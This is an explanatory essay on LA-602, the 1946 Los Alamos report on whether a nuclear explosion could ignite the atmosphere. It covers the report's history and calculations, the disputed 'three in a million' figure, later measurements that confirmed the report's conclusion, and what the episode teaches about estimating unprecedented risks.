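# LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, as a precedent for calculating unprecedented risks

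## What did the bomb's designers fear, and what odds did they give?

LA-602 is a 1946 report from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, titled "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs". In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could start self-sustaining nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. They argued that it could not, because the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. The worry arose in 1942, when the atomic bomb existed only as calculations. The physicists of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme to build the bomb) had to resolve it before Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb, on 16 July 1945. They could not do so by experiment, because a failed experiment would have killed everyone. For that reason, people who study risks to the whole of humanity,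 including many who write about artificial intelligence, still discuss the episode. They often cite a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, but that number does not appear in LA-602.

### Why air looked like a possible fuel

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium or plutonium and breaks it into two large pieces, which fly apart because both are positively charged. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, the annotated text of the lectures that opened the laboratory's work in 1943, Serber (1992) puts the energy of one split at about 170 million electronvolts (MeV), more than ten million times what an atom releases in ordinary burning. The split also releases a couple of neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. This reaction can't spread beyond the uranium or plutonium, so fission alone posed no threat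 to the atmosphere.

The bomb's designers feared fusion, in which light nuclei join or exchange parts and release energy. Nuclei repel one another because they all carry positive charge, so they react only if they collide very fast. In a gas, this requires a very high temperature. Physicists often state such temperatures as energies, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion kelvin. Fusion can spread without neutrons, much as a grass fire does, when burning material heats the material next to it. The reaction sustains itself if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, and otherwise dies out.

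Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are comparatively unstable. Two of them can react to form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 MeV. Oxygen nuclei are much more stable and yield little energy by comparison. In principle, then, the atmosphere is an enormous store of nuclear fuel, and the question was whether anything could ignite it and keep it burning.

The same question seemed to apply to the sea, since it is full of hydrogen and the Sun runs on hydrogen fusion. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells an account by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, in which J. Robert Oppenheimer brought him both fears together. Teller thought the fear about the ocean was mistaken, and said in a recollection published by Web of Stories, "Our worry was the air." He said that seawater has so few of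 the heavy hydrogen nuclei that might react that the shock of the explosion would scatter the energy before a reaction could get going.

### Berkeley, 1942

In July 1942 Oppenheimer, then in charge of the bomb's theory, gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to judge whether the weapon was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists Teller, Konopinski, Serber and Hans Bethe, who had worked out the nuclear reactions that power the stars, among those present. The group soon decided that the fission bomb was in good shape and turned to Teller's plan for a hydrogen bomb, which interested them more. In his plan, a fission explosion would ignite a mass of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. According to Serber, Teller arrived each morning with a new idea and Bethe refuted it overnight.

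The concern about igniting the atmosphere came out of this work. In a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller asking whether the heat of an atomic bomb, if it could ignite a vessel of deuterium, could also ignite the nitrogen in the air. Bethe examined whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other at all and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Serber remembered it as a question "only for a few hours". In a version that Los Alamos National Laboratory has published, Bethe came back after one hour and said "rubbish".

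These retellings leave out the arithmetic, but Bethe (1946) set out reasoning of this kind for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Much of the bomb's weight is inert material, he wrote, so it heats the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees, compared with some 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in a star, the likeliest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star also stays hot because radiation escapes from it slowly, whereas a small hot region in air or water loses its energy to its surroundings almost at once.

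In July 1942 the group had some reason to fear that nitrogen in the air might ignite, because they overestimated how readily deuterium would burn. Bethe told Horgan that they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and learned only later how hard it is. Chadwick and colleagues quote Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting, in which he wrote that one method for a hydrogen bomb "can be guaranteed to work", but the weapon took another decade.

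Most of what we know about that summer comes from participants' memories, recorded decades later. Teller warned in his memoirs that "our memories are selective; they delete some events and magnify others" (quoted in Dyson, 2007, *Edward Teller*). For instance, two accounts of how the news reached Compton differ, though both may be true. Serber says that Oppenheimer made the mistake of mentioning it on the telephone. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to see Compton, who drove him to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan to talk it over.

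In Bethe's telling, Oppenheimer went to Compton while the idea of igniting the atmosphere still alarmed him, and accepted Bethe's answer on his return. Compton therefore heard the fear before anyone could give him the refutation. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations, either Bethe's own or the better ones Konopinski made afterwards. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, is consistent with this account. In Wiescher and Langanke's summary of it, the two men concluded at the lake that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Nobody had yet measured the cross section for nitrogen fusion, which is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another for that reaction. Wiescher and Langanke note that the physicists could not rule out ignition without that measurement.

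### Why the question kept coming back

Serber blamed Compton for keeping the story alive. According to Serber, Compton talked, the matter "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and every so often after that an official would notice it and send the question back to the physicists. Teller remembered that Compton took the danger seriously enough to treat it as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

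By the time of the Trinity test, the theorists were joking about igniting the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether it would happen, and Bethe thought a few of them took it. On the morning of the test, Bethe himself worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might fail and leave the bomb a dud.

The public then took up the question, as the US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs in the Pacific in 1946, one of them under water. Bethe opened his article by remarking on how much people were already discussing a chain reaction in the air or the sea. According to Time, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition of either seemed "extremely unlikely". Wiescher recounts in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that the admiral commanding the Pacific tests gave a speech to reassure his critics that the water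 would not explode. Hydrogen bombs, with hundreds of times the energy of the first fission bombs, gave physicists a reason to re-examine the question. Bethe had already written in 1946 that a new, detailed study was essential before any test of an improved bomb.

### Who wrote LA-602, and when

Teller (1908–2003), who had raised the danger, co-wrote the case against it with Konopinski and Marvin. Chadwick and colleagues report that Konopinski trained at the University of Michigan, where George Uhlenbeck supervised his thesis, and then held a fellowship under Bethe at Cornell. Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student, which appears to be an error. Konopinski was a participant in his own right at Berkeley in 1942, and he suggested adding tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to the fuel of the hydrogen bomb. Marvin is the least known of the three, and Wiescher and Langanke describe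 him as a local technician.

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, the year after Trinity. Some popular accounts say that Teller and Konopinski delivered it six months before the test, but they confuse the report with earlier work at Los Alamos, where Teller put Konopinski on the problem during the war. Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. He also recalled "one or two very good papers", so there may have been an earlier write-up. The most exact record of the report's dates is the reference list in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which also dates the report's declassification to 2 February 1973.

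Other sources give different dates. A notice from the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates the report to April 1946, and Wiescher and Langanke put its declassification in 1979. It must have been first declassified before 1979, because in December 1975 Batzel was already citing it as declassified. The month of the report is harder to settle. The exact day given in a weapons laboratory's own reference list deserves more weight than the month given in a seminar notice, though the report could have been finished in the spring and issued in the summer.

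The people who fired the Trinity bomb in 1945 did not have LA-602, which dates from 1946. They had Bethe's estimate and the wartime calculations, and it is uncertain how closely the report follows them. LA-602 is also more cautious than Bethe was in conversation. It states that its arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but ends by calling for more work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

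### Three in a million

The famous odds come from "The Bomb – The End of the World?", a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* that the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the main passages. Compton describes the danger to the sea and the air and says it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck reports, in her own words, that he would not have gone ahead if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she adds, and the project continued.

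Buck claims that there was a limit to the risk Compton would have accepted and, separately, that somebody calculated the actual risk and found it just below that limit. The limit fits poorly with the remark about the Nazis, which reads as a refusal to accept any risk at all.

The figure might have been forgotten if Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, had not repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. Dudley warned in the article that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air and the oceans. The government asked Livermore about the article, and Batzel's letter was the laboratory's reply. In it he called such a reaction "completely impossible". Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."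 He said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

Much of this quarrel is about what a probability describes. Quantum mechanics gives two nuclei only some probability of reacting when they collide. But a cubic centimetre of air holds about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> nitrogen nuclei, and over so many collisions these chances average out. If heated air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction would die out every time, even in a thousand repetitions of Trinity. In that sense Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities. A figure like three in a million can only measure how likely it is that the physicists had the rates wrong, because of a bad cross section, say, or an effect nobody had thought of.

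Teller used odds in this way. He told Web of Stories that later measurements at Oak Ridge and new calculations had raised "our assurance", taking the odds from one in a million to none at all, or "one in many trillions". The odds fell because physicists had learned more about the air. In 1946 Bethe also left a little room for error in what physicists knew. He allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was false at some point that would invalidate the prediction, although he thought the danger of nuclear war immeasurably greater. When he answered Dudley thirty years later, he no longer allowed for such an error.

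The remaining factual disagreement is over whether any calculation ever produced the number, and Bethe has the better case that none did. LA-602 compares the rate at which hot air gains energy with the rate at which it loses it, and Bethe's 1946 article argues in a similar way. This comparison gives a ratio. Turning that ratio into a probability of catastrophe would have required an estimate of how likely the physics was to be wrong, which neither document attempts.

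It is harder to say whether Compton named three in a million as his limit. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that he probably did, because he never disputed Buck's account. He lived for three years after it appeared and was still giving lectures in the month before his death in 1962. His silence is weak evidence, since he may not have thought a magazine feature worth correcting. But Bethe, who wrote that Buck had misunderstood her conversation with Compton, was not part of it, and he wrote this fourteen years after Compton's death.

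## How does the report's calculation work?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the atmosphere as a possible fuel and looked for its ignition temperature, at which nuclear reactions would supply energy as fast as the hot air lost it. They calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and found that the loss was always larger than the gain, so there was no ignition temperature.

Some of the quantities were poorly known, so LA-602 follows a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". If air could not burn even with its reactivity exaggerated, real air could not burn either. For example, the report first assumes that the fragments of each reaction give up all their energy on the spot, although some would carry their energy out of the hot region.

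### How fast burning air would gain energy

The most dangerous reaction was between two nitrogen nuclei. They rarely merge into a single silicon nucleus, and when they do, the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't help sustain the burning. More often they exchange parts and fly apart as two new nuclei, such as magnesium and helium, or carbon and oxygen. Of these pairs, magnesium and helium release the most energy, 17.7 MeV, and the three physicists assumed that every reaction released that much.

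The reaction cross section had not been measured, so LA-602 uses the geometric cross section of the nuclei, about 2 barns. This assumes that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. The first version of the calculation applies this figure at all energies. The second accounts for the electrical repulsion between the nuclei, which acts as a barrier about 8.5 MeV high. Above the barrier, it keeps the 2 barns. Below it, nuclei can still react by quantum tunnelling, with a probability called the Gamow factor, which falls steeply as the energy falls.

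The nuclei in a hot gas move at many different speeds, so the physicists averaged the reaction rate over all of them. Wiescher and Langanke note that Teller and George Gamow had introduced this method in 1938 to work out how fast stars burn. For the version with a constant cross section, the result is a short formula:

energy gain per nucleus = ½ × (nuclei per cubic centimetre) × (cross section) × (mean relative speed) × (energy per reaction)

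The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or 116 billion kelvin, nitrogen nuclei approach one another at about 1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> centimetres per second on average, some 6% of the speed of light. The gain is then

½ × (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>-24</sup>) × (1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 17.7 MeV ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second,

or 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus. LA-602 gives the same result as 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. The square root appears because only the speed of the nuclei changes with temperature in this version, and speed grows as the square root of temperature.

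The physicists then considered whether other reactions could add much to this total. Air normally contains few protons (hydrogen nuclei), but they noted that an explosion over the ocean could add more by raising clouds of steam. They still set proton reactions aside, partly because the geometric cross section of a proton striking nitrogen is only about 1 barn, half what they had already assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen. Also, one of the two proton reactions that release enough energy to matter needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen.

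Fast protons, neutrons and helium nuclei from one fusion might also cause secondary reactions by striking fresh nitrogen before they slow down. Laboratories had already measured how neutrons and helium nuclei react with nitrogen, and the cross sections were only about an eighth of a barn even at the most favourable energies. The physicists had assumed 2 barns for the main reaction, so they judged that secondary reactions could not add significantly to the gain.

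Wiescher and Langanke identify one reaction that the analysis left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, the radioactive carbon used in dating. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not matter for ignition, since the reaction releases little energy and uses up the neutron that caused it.

### How fast it would lose energy

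Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. The fragments of a reaction first share their energy with other nuclei, because particles of similar mass exchange energy efficiently. Electrons are about 25,000 times lighter than nitrogen nuclei, so they pick up the energy more slowly. As they swerve past the charged nuclei, they give off X-rays (bremsstrahlung). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy out of the burning region.

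The nuclei and the electrons therefore have different temperatures. For each temperature of the nuclei, the physicists calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it away. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at only a few tenths of an MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, so a simpler calculation that put the electrons at 10 MeV too would have greatly overstated the energy loss, and therefore the margin of safety.

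Nitrogen is a poor fusion fuel partly because its nuclei carry seven units of charge. The charge raises the barrier to fusion and strengthens bremsstrahlung, the radiation an electron emits when a nucleus deflects it. Bremsstrahlung grows with the square of the charge, so an electron passing a nitrogen nucleus radiates about 49 times as much as one passing a nucleus of deuterium, the fuel in Teller's plan for a hydrogen bomb.

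A very large fireball might trap its own radiation, as a star does, but this would not keep the air hot enough either. The energy needed to fill a space with radiation grows as the fourth power of the temperature. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused, it would release about 57 million joules, only enough to fill that volume with radiation at roughly 17 million kelvin. The centre of an ordinary star is about that hot, and nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse with each other at that temperature.

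### Why the safety factor falls to 1.6

The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. At low temperatures it is very large, because almost no nuclei can get through the barrier. In his March 1946 article, Bethe made a similar comparison at 20 million degrees for the most likely reactions he could find, and estimated that the gain fell short of the loss by a factor of at least 10<sup>26</sup>.

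As the temperature rises, the gain climbs much faster than the loss. The share of collisions with enough energy to clear the barrier grows from about one in 500 at 1 MeV to about four in five at 10 MeV. The loss increases slowly because fast electrons take up energy from the nuclei less readily than slow ones, so the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei. Just beyond 10 MeV the safety factor is down to about 1.6, which the physicists called the "only disquieting feature" of their result. The gain there is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, so the loss must be a little over 2.

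The safety factor falls less steeply once most collisions have enough energy to cross the barrier. Further heating then raises the reaction rate only by making nuclei collide more often, roughly in proportion to the square root of the temperature.

Compressing the air would not help it burn. Doubling the density doubles both the rate at which each nucleus meets others and the rate at which each electron meets nuclei and radiates. The safety factor is therefore about the same at sea level, at high altitude or inside a shock wave.

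A safety factor of 1.6 means that the gain would have to be 60% larger for the air to burn. With everything else unchanged, the cross section would have to be 3.2 barns instead of 2. The true margin is larger than 1.6, because 2 barns was a deliberate overestimate and later measurements came out lower. The physicists still wrote that better experimental data on the cross section would be desirable.

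### How much air a bomb would have to heat

So far the calculation assumes that something has heated the air to 10 MeV, which is far hotter than any bomb gets. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the US government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, puts the hottest material in a fission bomb at several tens of millions of degrees, thousands of times cooler than 10 MeV. At such temperatures the Gamow factor is so small that probably not one pair of nitrogen nuclei would fuse, even if the whole atmosphere were that hot.

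The physicists also asked how much air a bomb would have to heat. If the hot region is too small, the fragments fly out of it before they share their energy, and the reaction stops. The helium nucleus travels farthest and carries about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released. In air this hot, the electrons move too fast to slow it down much, so it travels about 57 metres. A bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of at least that radius.

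Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> nuclei and 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV. A kilogram of uranium releases a little over 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV if every nucleus in it splits, so heating the nuclei would take about 1,400 tonnes of completely fissioned material. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who also counted the electrons, arrived at about 1,500 tonnes.

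For comparison, Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* puts Trinity's yield at 18,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of about one kilogram of material. Fissioning 1,500 tonnes would release about 500 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, the 50-megaton Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. Even that amount would be enough only if all the energy went into heating the air to the required temperature. The physicists expected at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy to do so, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes.

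LA-602 says that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb. A fission bomb turns much of its energy into radiation before the energy reaches the air, whereas burning deuterium radiates weakly because its nuclei carry only one unit of charge. The figure of 1% might therefore be too low. The report also mentions other effects that might leave less of a bomb's energy to heat the air but, in keeping with its policy, does not rely on them.

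### The 7-metre case and the "1000 cubic meters"

The required sphere would be much smaller if the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen instead of magnesium and helium. Carbon and oxygen nuclei carry more charge than helium nuclei, so they slow down sooner, and a sphere with a radius of 7 metres would hold them. Bethe, as quoted by Today I Found Out, said this reaction was the one Teller first brought up at Berkeley in 1942.

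The smaller sphere has about 1/540 of the volume of the larger one, so completely fissioning about three tonnes of material would heat it. This would release roughly as much energy as the Tsar Bomba, though a real explosion would not deliver all its energy to so small a volume of air. The size of the sphere is therefore a much weaker safeguard in the 7-metre case. However, the reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV. If every collision produced this reaction, the gain would be about 40% smaller and the lowest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

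The abstract of LA-602 mentions bombs "of the required volume (i.e., greater than 1000 cubic meters)", a figure that could have come from either of two calculations. It may be based on the volume of the 7-metre sphere, which is about 1,400 cubic metres, while that of the 57-metre sphere is nearly 800,000. But the abstract gives the figure as the volume of the bombs, which would fit a calculation based on deuterium fuel. Deuterium releases about five times as much energy per kilogram as uranium, so some 300 tonnes of it could heat the 57-metre sphere. As a liquid, that much deuterium would take up nearly 2,000 cubic metres.

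### How light would drain a larger fire

If a bomb heated enough air, the hot region would also lose energy through inverse Compton scattering. X-rays escape easily from a small hot region, but in a larger one they are likely to hit electrons on the way out. Because the electrons are so hot, the X-rays usually gain energy in these collisions. The electrons lose that energy and then take more from the nuclei.

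The effect of inverse Compton scattering depends on the size of the fire. In air of normal density, an X-ray travels about 40 metres or more before it hits an electron. Most X-rays would therefore leave a 7-metre sphere without a collision, but many produced in a 57-metre sphere would collide at least once. The scattering would do little to prevent a small fire from starting, but it would become stronger as the fire grew.

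The physicists modelled a large fire as a burning shell moving outward. Once the shell is wide enough, any part of it is nearly flat, so they treated it as a flat wave. X-rays would scatter many times before leaving the burning layer, taking up more energy as they went. The physicists estimated that this extra energy loss would become important after the wave had travelled about a hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They conceded that their numbers might be somewhat wrong, but argued that the fire must eventually go out as long as it spreads as a simple flat wave.

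### What the physicists left open

That condition leads to their first caveat, that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning" that might keep going where a flat wave would die out. They gave no example of such a mode, and their calculation of the Compton losses does not cover one. But the comparison of gain with bremsstrahlung does not depend on the shape of the fire, so such a mode would still have to overcome the safety factor of 1.6.

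LA-602 also warns that a reaction could do worldwide harm even if it stopped within a few hundred metres, through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. If all the nitrogen within 200 metres of the explosion fused, it would release about 450,000 megatons, some 9,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. A real reaction would stop before it fused all of this nitrogen, but even a small fraction of that energy would be a disaster. Inverse Compton scattering would protect the rest of the atmosphere, but only after the reaction had grown large.

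The abstract is worded more confidently than these caveats and the closing call for further work. It begins by saying that no self-propagating chain of reactions is "likely" to start, and ends by saying that Compton scattering will make one "impossible".

Partial quotations of the abstract may mislead readers. Inside Science prints most of it but leaves out the sentence about the disquieting safety factor, so the argument looks stronger than its authors thought it was. Wiescher and Langanke stop before the sentence about Compton scattering and take the abstract to mean that a danger remained with much larger bombs. The abstract denies this, although the report's estimate of the Compton losses supports only the claim that a fire started by such a bomb would go out after spreading some distance.

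## Was the argument strong enough to rely on?

Later measurements and calculations support the conclusion of LA-602. Nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed, so the true safety margin is wider than the factor of 1.6 it reported. But when the first bombs exploded, physicists had only a theoretical argument, and how far they could rely on it depended on how likely it was to contain a serious mistake.

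### What later measurements found

The least certain number in the calculation was the cross section of 2 barns for two nitrogen nuclei. Measuring it became urgent after January 1950, when President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. According to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, Alex Zucker arrived in August 1950, built a source of nitrogen ions, and installed a cyclotron, which accelerates ions along a spiral path, inside magnets left over from the uranium work. He and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the cross section and concluded that it was too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that the result was below the geometric value in LA-602.

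Accounts differ on whether Zucker knew the purpose of the measurement. According to Y-12, the ignition question was his assignment. Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker recalled nobody telling the experimenters its purpose directly, for security reasons. If they did not know, they were less likely to favour the reassuring answer.

Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976), in *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N*, measured the reaction from the top of the electrical barrier down to collision energies of about 4.6 MeV, a range where LA-602 relies on the smoothly falling Gamow factor. Some nuclear reactions have resonances, particular energies at which they become much more likely. A strong resonance below the barrier could have let nitrogen burn at a lower temperature than the Los Alamos physicists expected. Carbon and oxygen nuclei show resonances when they collide, but the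 nitrogen data showed none and were reproduced by a simple model of nuclei tunnelling through a barrier.

However, most collisions clear the barrier at a temperature of 10 MeV, where the safety factor is lowest. *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14* (DeYoung, Kolata and colleagues, 1982) reports measurements at collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV, which covers a little over half of the collisions in nitrogen at that temperature. The cross section levelled off at a lower value than earlier results for similar nuclei had suggested, and it fluctuated by only 1–2%.

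The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross section. Fusion between nuclei of this size usually levels off at around 1 barn, and using 1 barn instead of 2 raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2. At 0.8 barns it would be 4. LA-602 also overestimates the energy gain by assuming that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV. DeYoung and Kolata found eleven different nuclei left over from the collisions, and many of the possible outcomes release much less energy. For example, two nitrogen nuclei that become neon and two helium nuclei release only about 8 MeV.

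Theorists at the Livermore weapons laboratory also returned to the problem. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) worked out what any nuclear detonation would need to travel indefinitely through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered detonations in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in LA-602, and those in which the two are about equally hot. They also evaluated chains of fusion reactions, in which the products of one reaction set off others. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

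This approach is more general than LA-602's, which could not exclude a "less simple mode of burning". It uses a condition that every detonation of the type considered must meet, including those nobody has described in detail. It does not cover fires that do not spread through a flat layer.

According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, officials also employed the physicist Gregory Breit to make sure that a bomb could not start a runaway reaction. The foundation's account does not distinguish the Manhattan Project from the later development of the hydrogen bomb, so the date of his work is uncertain.

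### What surviving the tests proves

The largest nuclear explosion grew at least 2,500-fold between 1945 and 1961, from Trinity to the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, and the air did not ignite. Wiescher, in *Historical Developments and Moments in Nuclear Astrophysics*, treats the Tsar Bomba as the demonstration that there was no danger.

The tests rule out any unsuspected process that would have ignited the air at the temperatures and yields that bombs reached. They do not check the safety factor of 1.6, because no bomb heated the air to anywhere near 10 MeV.

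If a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to record it. Anyone who looks back on the tests will therefore find that none of them did, however dangerous they were. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg discuss this difficulty with using past tests as evidence in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already noticed it in arguments about particle colliders.

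This difficulty is limited for the physics of air. Air in a given state either burns or does not, so anyone alive after the Tsar Bomba can be confident that an identical explosion would not ignite the atmosphere either. The difficulty is greater when judging whether the physicists had a reliable way of assessing the danger. If they had trusted an argument with a one in ten chance of being fatally wrong, they would probably have survived anyway, and historians would now have the same record that they would have if the argument had been perfect.

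A near miss would have been more informative, because people could have survived to report it. If air had come close to burning, some of its nitrogen would have fused, and the explosion would have released more energy than the bomb's fuel could supply. No test is known to have done this. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check for risk estimates in general, testing whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

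### The chance that the argument is wrong

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, Ord and colleagues point out, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X stands for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number in the experts' report. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster in that case.

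In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader also thinks that, even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. The result is

(10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>-6</sup>,

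or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's own estimate smaller would hardly change the total.

The chance of a mistake in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with flaws is higher, although it may be lower in physics. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though such errors can be fatal. These are loose comparisons for a calculation by leading physicists, but they make it hard to defend a figure like one in a billion for the chance of a mistake.

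The strongest version of LA-602's conclusion is Bethe's later statement that ignition is "simply impossible". Under that version, P(X|A) is zero, so the first term of the formula is zero too. The remaining risk is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of ignition if it is.

Nobody knows how likely the argument was to be seriously wrong, or how likely ignition would have been if it was, so any values are only illustrations. LA-602 describes its own argument as complex and lacking experimental support, so suppose it had a one in a hundred chance of being seriously wrong. If the chance of ignition given a flaw was one in ten thousand, the total risk would be one in a million. If that chance was one in ten million, the total risk would be one in a billion. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a one in a million risk means about 2,300 expected deaths, not counting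 the later generations who would never have been born.

Much therefore depends on P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should assume it is tiny without a substantive reason. Trinity had such a reason, because many possible mistakes in LA-602 would have been harmless. For instance, if the physicists had overestimated the energy loss by a factor of two, air at 10 MeV might have been able to burn, but Trinity could not have heated air to that temperature.

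Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning could forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, because any proof that it won't destroy the world might be flawed. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Teller had proposed a definite mechanism by which a bomb might ignite the air, so there was no similar reason to think that refraining from the test was as dangerous in this respect.

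### What pessimistic assumptions leave out

The policy of exaggerating the danger worked well for the cross section and left room for mistakes elsewhere. With a true cross section of 1 barn, air would not have burned even if Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overestimated the energy loss threefold.

Exaggerating a quantity only helps if it is already in the calculation, though. Raising the cross section for nitrogen fusion does not reveal a reaction that nobody included. Ord and colleagues therefore say that conservative estimates are not enough, and they distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something the theory allows, or someone may make an arithmetic mistake.

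Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is one of their examples of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated that the planet had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years, but its true age is about 4.5 billion years. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so he could not have allowed for it by choosing more cautious numbers.

Only a few years before the Berkeley meeting, some of the world's best physicists had overlooked fission, the process behind the bomb, while it was happening in their own laboratories. It was therefore reasonable in 1942 to wonder what else they had missed. Wiescher recounts that Fermi believed he had made elements heavier than uranium by bombarding it with neutrons, and he received the Nobel Prize in 1938. Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann and Lise Meitner then showed that the uranium was splitting.

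### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious error of this kind eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and treated the other form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more tritium to fuse than they had planned, and the additional fusion released more neutrons, which split more of the bomb's uranium.

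Lithium-7 is stable and broke up only because neutrons struck it, so Ord and colleagues are not quite right to describe the missing process as its decay. The break-up absorbs a little energy, and the surplus came from the reactions that followed. But their main point, that the designers left out a reaction that mattered despite knowing the relevant theory and the stakes, still holds.

The physicists behind LA-602 could have made a similar mistake when they set aside proton reactions and secondary reactions.

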